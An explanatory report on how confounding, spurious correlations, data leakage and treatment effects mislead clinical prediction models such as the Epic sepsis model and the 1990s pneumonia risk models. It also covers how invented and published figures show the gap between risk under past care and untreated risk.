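# Confounding, spurious correlation and opacity in clinical machine-learning models, and responsibility for the decisions they inform

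## Clinical prediction models, confounding and spurious correlation defined

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's diagnosis or future outcome from recorded data or images. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 such models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, and note that very few reach routine use. All of them work by correlation, because training picks out whatever features of past patients went along with the outcome. Some of those features reflect how ill the patients were, but others reflect which treatment they received, which tests a doctor ordered, what the hospital billed or which machine took the image. A model can also be opaque, meaning that its users cannot find out what its output depends on. A clinician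 may then be unable to tell a sound recommendation from one based on an accidental correlation in the records, and if the patient is harmed, it is unclear who should answer for it.

Suppose an emergency physician is treating a 67-year-old patient with a cough, a mild fever and a fast pulse. The record system shows a score of 40 out of 100 for sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a product of the American health-records company Epic Systems, recalculates this score every 15 minutes. Epic counted 731 hospitals using this version in August 2025. If the physician follows the score, the patient gets blood cultures, intravenous antibiotics and probably a bed, all unnecessary if the alarm is false. If she waits and the alarm is true, the delay is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis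 Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) reports how the model performed on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, a threshold score of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases, and one in four flagged patients had sepsis. At the University of Michigan, the threshold that caught 60% was 14, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. A physician at Emory could therefore know that roughly a quarter of patients above the threshold have sepsis, but not whether a particular patient's score of 40 comes from failing kidneys, his age, or tests ordered by a colleague on the previous shift who already suspected an infection.

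### How developers train a model

Developers start from the records of past patients. Each record supplies inputs, such as age, vital signs, laboratory values, diagnoses and the drugs a nurse has given, and a label, the recorded answer that the model has to reproduce. An algorithm then searches a large family of functions for the one whose outputs lie closest to the labels. With inputs xᵢ and label yᵢ for patient i, and a loss L that grows as the output departs from the label, the algorithm looks for the function f that makes

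(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible over the n patients in the training data. The original Epic model was a penalised logistic regression, which gives every input one fixed weight and holds the weights down to avoid extremes. Version 2 is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees: a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. In both cases nothing in the sum refers to the reason why an input goes together with a label. Any input that lowers the average error is a candidate.

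The label for sepsis is less certain than the word "answer" suggests, because researchers usually assemble it from the patient's record. As Wong and colleagues applied the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as septic if two criteria are met. The first depends on what doctors did. They must have ordered a culture of some body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics, the first of them within a set window around that order. The second is that a standard score of organ function worsened by two points or more at about the same time.

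### AUC, calibration and validation

Researchers check whether the function works on other patients by applying it to test data, which are records from patients not included in the training data. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained its copy of version 2 on about 250,000 adult encounters from the first five months of 2023. Dutta and colleagues then tested it on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024, with the scores hidden from the treating clinicians.

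The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the same model and the same patients in Massachusetts, the AUC was 0.89 against the Sepsis-3 label, 0.85 against the definition that the US public-health agency uses for surveillance, and 0.94 against a definition built on the federal rules for grading hospitals.

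AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every patient's predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged, even though predictions that were correct are now half what they should be. Calibration measures whether the predicted risks themselves are accurate. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the outcome. The sepsis score is not presented as a probability, and Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Researchers often don't report calibration. In the systematic review *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, 82% of the articles that externally validated such scores reported how well the scores separated patients with and without the outcome, and 18% reported calibration.

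Most of a model's alarms can be false even when its AUC is high. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the Epic model had an AUC of 0.92, the highest of the four sites, but four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis, because fewer than 2% of the patients in the analysis had it.

Where the test patients come from matters as much as the measure. Internal validation uses new patients from the institutions that supplied the training data, and external validation uses patients from other institutions. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for gallbladder surgery, points out that a random split of one source population is internal validation, even when a study calls it external. QRISK3, a score that British general practitioners use when they consider prescribing statins, is a borderline case. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction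 algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) reports training on 7.89 million patients from 981 practices and testing on 2.67 million from 328 others, but all the practices were in England and contributed data to the same database.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first Epic model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. For version 2, the company reported 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites it chose itself, and Wong and colleagues, working independently, found 0.82 to 0.92 at four others. Each of those four sites had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the independent study was, strictly speaking, closer to an internal validation. The figures therefore don't show how well version 2 would perform at a hospital that used it without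 fine-tuning.

None of these measures depends on which inputs produced the score. AUC is calculated only from scores and labels, so two models that rank the same patients in the same order have the same AUC even if they use different inputs. A great many functions will rank them in much the same order. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

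One sepsis model might use the level of lactate in the blood, which tends to rise in sepsis, while another uses only whether somebody has ordered a lactate test. In a hospital whose doctors order the test for the patients who look worst, the two models could have similar AUCs. A similar effect may explain a result from Massachusetts, where a model's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first lactate order. Wong and colleagues made a similar check and found drops of at most 0.02. The teams cut their data in different ways, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The overall AUC cannot show whether a model relies on doctors' test orders, so both teams needed a separate analysis to examine this.

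### Confounding

Suppose 2,000 patients have the same infection, 1,000 severely and 1,000 mildly, and doctors give a drug to half of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Received the drug | Died | Did not receive it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

The drug saves lives in every row above the bottom one. The bottom row, read alone, makes the drug look deadly because doctors gave it mostly to the severely ill, who die more often with or without it. The treated group therefore has four times as many severe cases as the untreated group.

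Severity is a confounder here: a factor that influences two others (who gets the drug and who dies) and so creates an association between them that neither causes. Let A be 1 for patients who received the drug and 0 for the rest, let Y be 1 for death and 0 for survival, and let s stand for the level of severity. The crude difference is

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = 0.25 − 0.16 = +0.09.

The adjusted difference compares treated with untreated patients inside each level of severity, then averages the results according to each level's share of all patients:

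Σₛ P(s) × (E[Y | A=1, s] − E[Y | A=0, s]) = 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.40) + 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.075.

On average, the drug lowers the risk of death by 7.5 percentage points. Confounding bias is the difference between the association in the data and the causal effect. Here it is 9 − (−7.5) = 16.5 points, more than twice the size of the effect.

The adjusted difference is a causal effect only under a condition that VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, state in terms of what would have happened to each patient. Y₁ is a patient's outcome with the drug, Y₀ is the outcome without it, and the causal effect is E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]. In the example, 17.5% of all 2,000 patients would die if everyone got the drug and 25% if no one did, a difference of −7.5 percentage points. The formula recovers that difference as long as Y₁ and Y₀ are independent of A given s, which means that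 among equally ill patients, those who received the drug were just as likely to die to begin with as those who did not. If the doctors had held the drug back from severe patients with failing kidneys, the condition would not hold and −7.5 would be wrong too. Records alone can seldom show whether the condition holds, because, as VanderWeele and Shpitser observe, testing for confounding usually requires experimental data or strong assumptions.

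The important figure for a prediction model in this example is 25%, the average untreated risk, which is the risk patients would run if doctors withheld the drug. A model trained on these records with the drug as an input, but not severity, would output 16% for a patient without the drug. That output is perfectly calibrated, because it matches the death rate among patients who went untreated. But a doctor who took it for the risk of withholding the drug would underestimate that risk by nine percentage points on average, and by much more for a severe case.

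Real models produce the same effect. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) used equations that other researchers had fitted to the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the equations predicted an 11% five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Changing only the medication input to "no" lowered the prediction to 8%. This difference is not a reason to stop her medication. Most likely, earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the equations leave out, led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the risk.

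VanderWeele and Shpitser define a confounder as a pre-exposure covariate that belongs to a minimal sufficient set. A set is minimal sufficient if adjusting for all of it removes the confounding but adjusting for only part of it does not. Severity meets this definition because adjusting for it alone removes the confounding, which would otherwise remain. Statisticians and epidemiologists traditionally described a confounder as any variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser reject that definition as inadequate because adjusting for some such variables introduces bias where there was none.

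Restricting adjustment to factors from before the exposure matters in practice. Early in the pandemic, an analysis of the records of more than 17 million British adults adjusted for respiratory disease, among many other factors, and found a lower hazard of dying of covid-19 in current smokers than in non-smokers. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so the adjustment probably hid part of the harm from smoking. The analysts had warned against a causal reading, but van Geloven and colleagues report that policy-makers in France still came close to excluding smokers from the measures that shielded vulnerable people.

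### Chance, selection, proxy labels and leakage

Other faults in the data can mislead a model in ways that resemble confounding but need different remedies. One is chance. When there are few patients and many inputs, some inputs will correlate with the outcome by luck. Collins and colleagues showed this with records from a trial of trauma patients, combining four real predictors of death with ten columns of noise. A model fitted to all 20,207 patients had an AUC of 0.815. Models fitted to small samples had AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1 when measured on the same patients used to train them. Adding patients fixes this problem but not confounding. The drug in the table above would still look deadly with two million patients instead of two thousand.

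Selection bias, also known as collider bias, arises when the two variables under study both influence who gets into the data. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model for covid-19 infection built on data from a phone app. Suppose that people who exercise little are more likely to use the app, and so are people with symptoms. An app user who exercises a lot is then more likely than average to be there because of symptoms, so exercise is associated with infection among app users even if it makes no difference in the whole population. App use is a collider here, meaning a common effect of the two variables. Restricting the data by a collider creates a false association, whereas adjusting for a confounder, which is a common cause, removes one.

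A model trained on a proxy label learns to predict a substitute for what its developers want to know, and the problem lies in that substitute. *AI-driven healthcare* (Sorn, San and Lorn, 2026) describes an American programme that used health spending in place of need for care and rated Black patients healthier than equally ill white ones. In such a case, the correlation between inputs and label may be real, and the model may predict the label very well.

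Data leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information that derives from the answer it is meant to predict, or that would not be available at the time of prediction. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor of sepsis. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent early warnings reflected the doctors' own judgement. Wong and colleagues name this as one likely reason the model performed worse in independent tests than in the developer's.

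### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

In statistics a spurious correlation is one that does not come from a causal relation between the two variables. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject in machine learning, begins from this sense: the relation is either a coincidence or the work of some external variable. Most researchers in machine learning do not keep to it. When Bell and Wang went through 287 papers on the subject they found a causal definition in 12. In 126 of the papers a correlation was objectionable because it fails to hold in new data, and in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task. Others objected that a human would not use it, or that using it does social harm. (A paper could count under several headings.)

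*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) offers a definition that suits medicine better. The task determines which inputs are relevant, and any correlation between the label and some other input is spurious. Such a correlation holds in the data but does not reflect the relation that the developers want the model to capture, and it may not hold elsewhere. It becomes a shortcut if the trained model bases its output on it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world at large. Waterbirds do spend their time near water, for example, but a lake in a picture is not evidence of the shape of a bird's beak. Others enter with the sample, as when a photographer's tag appears only on pictures of one kind of bird. Hospital identity in chest X-rays is a well-known medical example of this second kind.

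Training does not inherently favour relevant inputs, so a model tends to rely on a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler to learn or the relevant inputs are noisier. Medical records contain many potential shortcuts, since a ticked box, for example, is a cleaner signal than a slow change in a patient's breathing.

The meaning of "confounder" has also shifted, and many machine-learning papers apply the word to the misleading cue itself. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs and called the patient's sex the confounder, but the caption of their causal diagram uses the word for a factor that influences both sex and fluid. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning, and this report does so from here on. A confounder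 is a common cause, and a shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model uses. In the invented example, severity is the confounder. If a model predicted death from the drug chart, the higher death rate among treated patients would be the shortcut.

### When a non-causal correlation does harm

A correlation can be useful without being causal. Fever does not cause pneumonia, but it is good evidence of it, and most diagnosis infers causes from effects in this way. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon governs both, so the brightness of the night predicts the tidal range fairly well, but adding artificial light would not change the tide. If a model is used only to forecast, perhaps to help a ward plan its care or a family prepare, the correlation just has to hold for new patients as it did for earlier ones.

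The correlation may not hold in another hospital. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of severe and mild cases as the 2,000 patients in the example, and the same drug has the same effect in each group, but doctors there give it to half of the severe patients and half of the mild ones. In that hospital, 17.5% of the treated patients die and 25% of the untreated. The association has changed sign only because the doctors prescribe differently. A model that predicts death from the drug chart alone has an AUC of 0.57 in the first hospital but 0.44 in the second, where it ranks patients worse than chance. Internal validation at the first hospital could not have revealed this danger, because the prescribing habit that produced the correlation was present in the test data too.

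A correlation can also change because people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. To spare dying patients the side-effects of needless radiotherapy, a medical centre decides to reserve it for those with the longest expected survival. Its model predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth, and is accurate because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the new rule treats the patients who would not benefit instead of those who would. Patients with fast-growing tumours now die even sooner, consistent with the model's prediction, and the survival gap between the two groups widens. Monitoring only the AUC would show no deterioration and perhaps an improvement.

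The case is hypothetical, and the accompanying proofs assume a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a treatment that previously went to everyone or to no one. In this setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that good performance on past data, even in external validation, does not guarantee that acting on the model will help. More surprisingly, they also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction was useless for the decision, because it could stay calibrated only if nobody's outcome changed. The problem is plausible in less simple settings too. A pneumonia model that gives asthmatic patients a low risk because hospitals have always treated them promptly stops being accurate once doctors use it to send those patients home.

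### Age as a hard case

Age is difficult to classify under these definitions. It contributes causally to many diseases, so its correlation with them is not spurious in the statistical sense. In Massachusetts, patients with sepsis under the Sepsis-3 label had a median age of 69, compared with 55 for the others, and removing age from the inputs would probably make a model worse. Yet researchers worry about models that rely on age. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, observe that a causal link between disease and an attribute of this kind makes shortcut learning difficult to diagnose.

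Suppose a disease is twice as common in people over 60 as in younger people. A developer takes the older patients in the training data from a specialist ward and the younger ones from a screening programme, so in the data the disease is six times as common among the older patients. A model trained on these data will reproduce the factor of six. A factor of two is the real difference between the age groups, and the remaining factor of three comes from how the developer selected the patients. In an ordinary clinic, the model will then raise too many alarms for older patients and miss disease in younger ones. Only part of the association is spurious, so instead of asking whether age is a shortcut, it makes more sense to ask whether the model gives age more weight than the relation between age and disease justifies in the patients it will be used on.

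Even the correct weight can be too much for some purposes. A model that estimates who will have a heart attack in the next ten years should use all the predictive information in age. But an emergency physician already knows that her patient is 67. If his age has made her more suspicious and also contributes to the score of 40, she counts it twice. To correct for that, she would need to know how much of the 40 is due to age, and the score comes with no reliable breakdown.

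## When past treatment hides a patient's risk

Medical records show how patients fared under the care they received, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how that patient would fare without that care. A model can predict the recorded outcomes accurately and still be badly wrong about what would happen without care. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s study of pneumonia.

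### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could estimate, before admission, a pneumonia patient's probability of death. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home with antibiotics, which would save money and spare low-risk patients the infections and other dangers of a hospital stay.

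Neural networks were the most accurate method, but they pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums that people can't easily interpret. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On another their lead was about 0.02. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

The reason was a rule found in the same study using a less accurate program, which learned if-then rules. The rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team put this to its doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor. The doctors said the pattern was probably real, because hospitals treated asthmatics with pneumonia so quickly and aggressively that fewer of them died.

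The team knew how to correct the networks' error on asthma, for instance by dropping the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. It withheld the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, and a network would recommend sending them home too. The logistic regression had picked up the same asthma pattern, but the team could see its weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive.

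Nobody observed the neural networks using the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned it, given that a simpler method had. Caruana (2017) says only "probably" in the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*. The inference is reasonable, because the pattern was in the data and the networks fitted the data best. The team could have checked it by switching the asthma input on and off and comparing the outputs, but that would not have shown them which other inputs to check.

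The explanation for the pattern is partly conjecture too. In the 2015 version, asthmatics usually went straight to intensive care. In Caruana's later version, the doctors said asthmatics were probably admitted at once, possibly to intensive care, and probably also sought help sooner because they pay attention to their breathing. Neither version gives a figure. If early arrival explains part of the low death rate, an asthmatic sent home with antibiotics might keep some of that advantage. Because the networks were never used, the harm to asthmatics is only a prediction.

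### An example with numbers

Invented figures show how large the harm could be. Suppose asthmatics with pneumonia run a 30% risk of death if the hospital sends them home and a 5% risk in intensive care. Doctors have been sending 90% of them to intensive care, and the other 10% were no more or less ill. The death rate among asthmatics in the records is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%.

If 75 of every 1,000 asthmatics with pneumonia die, compared with about 110 of every 1,000 pneumonia patients overall, asthma looks protective. Suppose the hospital adopts a model trained on these records and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%. All the asthmatics go home, and their deaths rise from 75 to 300 per 1,000. Sending them all to intensive care would have reduced deaths to 50 per 1,000.

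The 7.5% prediction was correct for the care that asthmatics used to get. Caruana points out that an insurer setting premiums and reserves should use this kind of prediction, so a model can be right for that purpose and still be dangerous when used for another.

In this example, the history of asthma comes first and prompts the intensive care, so intensive care is not a confounder. If the doctors' explanation is right, a history of asthma did lower a patient's risk under the old policy, by getting the patient better treatment. The correlation is spurious only for the task of finding out who could safely stay at home.

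Sometimes the error looks plausible. Had doctors sent 70% of the asthmatics to intensive care instead of 90%, the death rate in the records would have been 12.5%, slightly above average. A model that treated asthma as a mild risk factor would not seem surprising, yet the risk at home would still be 30%. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, regard this weakening of a risk factor as a subtler problem than the paradoxical asthma finding. A doctor's suspicion of the model saved the 1990s team, but it gives no protection against an error that looks plausible.

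### A model that experts can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets. It had 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and 46 inputs for each patient. They trained a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the rest. Its equation is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g turns a probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1−p)). β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one input, and each fᵢⱼ gives the joint contribution of two, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The algorithm fits the single curves first, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much each would add to the model. Here it kept ten, so the model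 has 56 terms, and an expert can view each one as a graph or heat map.

Because the model adds its terms together, each term's effect is easy to work out. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. The age term adds 0.35 for patients of about 85 or older and subtracts 0.25 for those under 50. If a patient's other terms cancel out, the predicted risk is about 14% in the older group and 8% in the younger group.

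The GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees. Caruana later described the GA2M as equal to the best of the old neural networks, although the 2015 results table does not include them.

The new model's asthma graph showed the same lower risk as the old rule. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The other terms stay the same, and because every term averages zero over the training patients, removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s team had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. In the slides, Caruana concludes that experts must be able to understand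 and edit a model before anyone uses it on patients.

### What editing cannot recover

An expert who redraws the asthma term has to decide how high to draw it. In the invented example, for a patient whose other terms cancel out, the records would put the asthma term at about −0.41. Setting it to zero gives a predicted risk of 10.9%, the dataset average, while reaching the true 30% would require a value of about +1.26. The expert can easily see from the graph that the sign is wrong, but the correct height depends on what happens to asthmatics at home. None of the 46 inputs records whether a patient went to intensive care, so they can't be used to separate treated asthmatics from untreated ones.

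Removing the asthma input and retraining can make matters worse, because other inputs are correlated with asthma. One of the 46 inputs is wheezing. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 asthmatics with a death rate of 7.5% and 9,000 other patients with a death rate of 11%. In each group 800 patients wheeze, and wheezing makes no difference to the risk. The death rate among the 1,600 wheezing patients is then 9.25%. A model without the asthma input will give all of them a risk below 10%, so the hospital will send home 800 asthmatics and 800 people who never had asthma. Nobody can spot the problem from the asthma graph, because the model no longer has one. For this sort of reason, Caruana insists on keeping the offending inputs in the model and editing their terms.

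Editing without retraining avoids that problem, but it removes an effect completely only if the edited term contains all of it. Caruana illustrates this with 10x, which can also be written as 5x + 5x or as 100x − 90x without changing the predictions. An effect can likewise be divided between a single term and the pairs that contain it, so the algorithm is designed to put as much as possible into the single terms. An effect could also be split between two inputs that usually occur together. If most asthmatics in the data are also recorded as having chronic lung disease, part of the benefit of intensive care may end up in the lung-disease term and remain after the asthma term is deleted.

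Caruana and colleagues warn that their model still rests on correlation, and that adding or removing inputs would change the graphs of the others. For example, the predicted risk jumps at about age 86, and they could not tell whether doctors were treating the very old differently or whether the jump was an artefact of the model. An expert who sees the age term can ask this question, but needs other evidence to answer it.

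### Risk under past care and untreated risk

The asthma example involves two different risks, and van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, define both. Let T be the time until the outcome, t the end of the period of interest, and X whatever the doctor knows about the patient at the start. The risk under past care is

P(T ≤ t | X),

the probability of the outcome if doctors go on treating such patients as they did in the training data. The untreated risk is

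P(Tᵛ⁼∞ ≤ t | X),

where v is the time at which treatment starts. Setting v to infinity means that it never does. For the invented asthmatics, the risk under past care is 7.5% and the untreated risk is 30%.

Intensive care for pneumonia starts almost at once, but many treatments start months or years after the prediction. Sperrin and colleagues use the term "treatment drop-in" for cases where patients in the training data begin a treatment after the time of prediction and before the outcome. A developer cannot use the later treatment as an input, because no one knows at the time of prediction who will get it.

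Past treatment affects the British heart-risk score QRISK3. Its developers selected people who were not taking statins at the start, but ignored any statins those people began during the next ten years. The score therefore estimates risk in a population where statins protected some people. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that a doctor who reads it as the untreated risk will underestimate that risk and may prescribe too little. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) notes that national guidelines recommend considering a statin when the score exceeds 10%. A patient whose untreated risk is 11% could score below 10% because similar patients in the data took statins.

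The gap can be large. Van Geloven and colleagues used the records of 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. They calculated several ten-year risks for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

| Event within ten years | Risk |
|---|---|
| Death, if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |
| Death, with transplants allocated as in the past | 43% |
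| Death before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Either death or a transplant | 95% |

The model used only age and type of dialysis, and was not intended for clinical use. Each of the four rows is a valid answer to a question about this patient's future, but only the top row helps decide whether to transplant. The figures in the other rows depend on how kidneys were allocated in the past, so they stop being accurate once doctors change the allocation.

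Developers often estimate one kind of risk and recommend the model for a decision that needs another. In *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022) reviewed 33 early prognostic models for covid-19. For 21, the developers recommended the model for decisions about starting treatment but had not estimated patients' risk without treatment. For another seven, it was unclear which risk the model estimated. Only five matched their stated purpose, and all five predicted a combined outcome that counted treatment as an event.

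### When a harmful model looks accurate

Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, it changes the outcomes later used to judge the model. In the asthma example, monitoring would eventually reveal a problem. For the 1,000 asthmatics and 9,000 others from before, a model that uses asthma as its only input has an AUC of 0.52 under the old policy. After the hospital starts sending asthmatics home, they die more often than the patients the model rated as riskier, and the AUC falls to 0.42. External validation beforehand, at a hospital that also sent its asthmatics to intensive care, would not have revealed the problem.

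In other situations the AUC rises even though more patients die. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a centre reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow group, but without it only 20% of the fast group would survive. A model that predicts survival from tumour growth has an AUC of 0.60. The centre then withdraws radiotherapy from the fast group because of its poor prognosis. A hundred more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

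Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple set-up, where the model has one yes-or-no input and the old policy was to treat either everyone or no one. Under the new policy, doctors treat a patient only if the model's output f(x) exceeds a threshold λ, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if the new policy worsens the outcome for either of the two groups defined by the input, and self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.

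Suppose the model predicts a good outcome, such as survival, and doctors treat only patients with a high predicted chance of that outcome. If the treatment harms neither these patients nor those with a low predicted chance, the model is self-fulfilling. If doctors used to treat everyone, and the treatment was helping the patients who no longer get it, the model is also harmful.

We therefore can't interpret a rise or fall in the AUC without knowing the old policy and who gets treatment under the new one. The table lists the possibilities in this simple setting, except cases in which no outcomes change.

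| Who gets treatment under the model | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

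The top row matters as much as the radiotherapy case. If a hospital starts giving an effective drug to patients the model identifies as high-risk, fewer of them have the bad outcome. Their outcome rate moves closer to that of low-risk patients, so the model's AUC falls. If the hospital then withdrew the model for poor performance, it would lose a tool that was helping patients.

The asthma case does not fit the set-up exactly, because doctors were already treating asthmatics differently. It most resembles the row in which a hospital that used to treat everyone now treats only high-risk patients, where a falling AUC is a sign of harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave past policies that treated patients differently, and inputs with more than two values, to future work. In simulations within their set-up, they found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects,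 and in some of these the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

A calibration check would detect the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. But many researchers recommend updating a model whose performance drifts. An update would lower the prediction to 20%, which would match the outcomes again, and the patients would still not get radiotherapy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some care-givers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose care-givers don't have access.

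### Estimating the risk under a chosen treatment

A developer can try to estimate the untreated risk from records of both treated and untreated patients. One common technique is inverse probability weighting, which gives each patient a weight of one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. If doctors sent home 100 of 1,000 asthmatics, each of those 100 counts as ten patients.

Van Geloven and colleagues list three assumptions that such estimates need. Exchangeability, usually the hardest to satisfy, means that the developer has corrected for every confounder. Suppose the 100 asthmatics whom doctors sent home were the mildest cases, and ten of them died. Weighting them by ten would give an untreated risk of 10%, when the true figure for all asthmatics is 30%. Positivity means that the data include, for every type of patient, some who received the treatment and some who did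 not. If every asthmatic had gone to intensive care, their risk at home could not be estimated from the records. Consistency means that a patient's untreated outcome would be the same in a world without the treatment as it is in the real one. It fails if people behave more cautiously when they know that no treatment is available.

A method designed to estimate untreated risk can still produce a number that is too low if the developer lacks the necessary measurements. This happened when Prosepe and colleagues analysed data on 22,251 Dutch hospital patients with covid-19, treating intensive care as the treatment. For a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, the estimated 28-day risk of death was 40% under the care that patients had received, and 39% if no one ever went to intensive care. Taken literally, that would mean intensive care did such patients slightly more harm than good.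 Prosepe and colleagues instead blame unmeasured confounding, since the data did not include breathing rate or oxygen levels, which doctors would look at when choosing whom to move to intensive care.

Developers can also take a treatment's effect from randomised trials and combine it with an ordinary prediction model. Sperrin and colleagues discuss a proposal by Xu and colleagues for heart-risk scores, which fixes the effect of statins at the value found in trials. Developers then don't have to assume that the records contain every confounder, but they do have to assume that the drug works as well in ordinary patients as in the trial participants. For the asthmatics, there is no obvious trial to use, because it would be unethical to send half of them home at random.

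The estimated benefit of an intervention can vary considerably with the method used. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, compared several methods on the records of 453,451 people in New Zealand primary care. The simplest, which they believe doctors often use, is to change an input and read off the new prediction. For smokers with a median five-year cardiovascular risk of 3.9%, changing "smoker" to "ex-smoker" lowered the median to 2.5%, whereas a causal estimate put it at 2.8%. For people with high blood pressure, the median risk was 4.9%, and causal estimates of the median after a reduction in blood pressure ranged from 3.2% to 4.5%, so the largest estimated benefit was about four times the smallest. The starting risks came from a conventional model and presumably already reflected some of the drugs that patients began taking during the follow-up.

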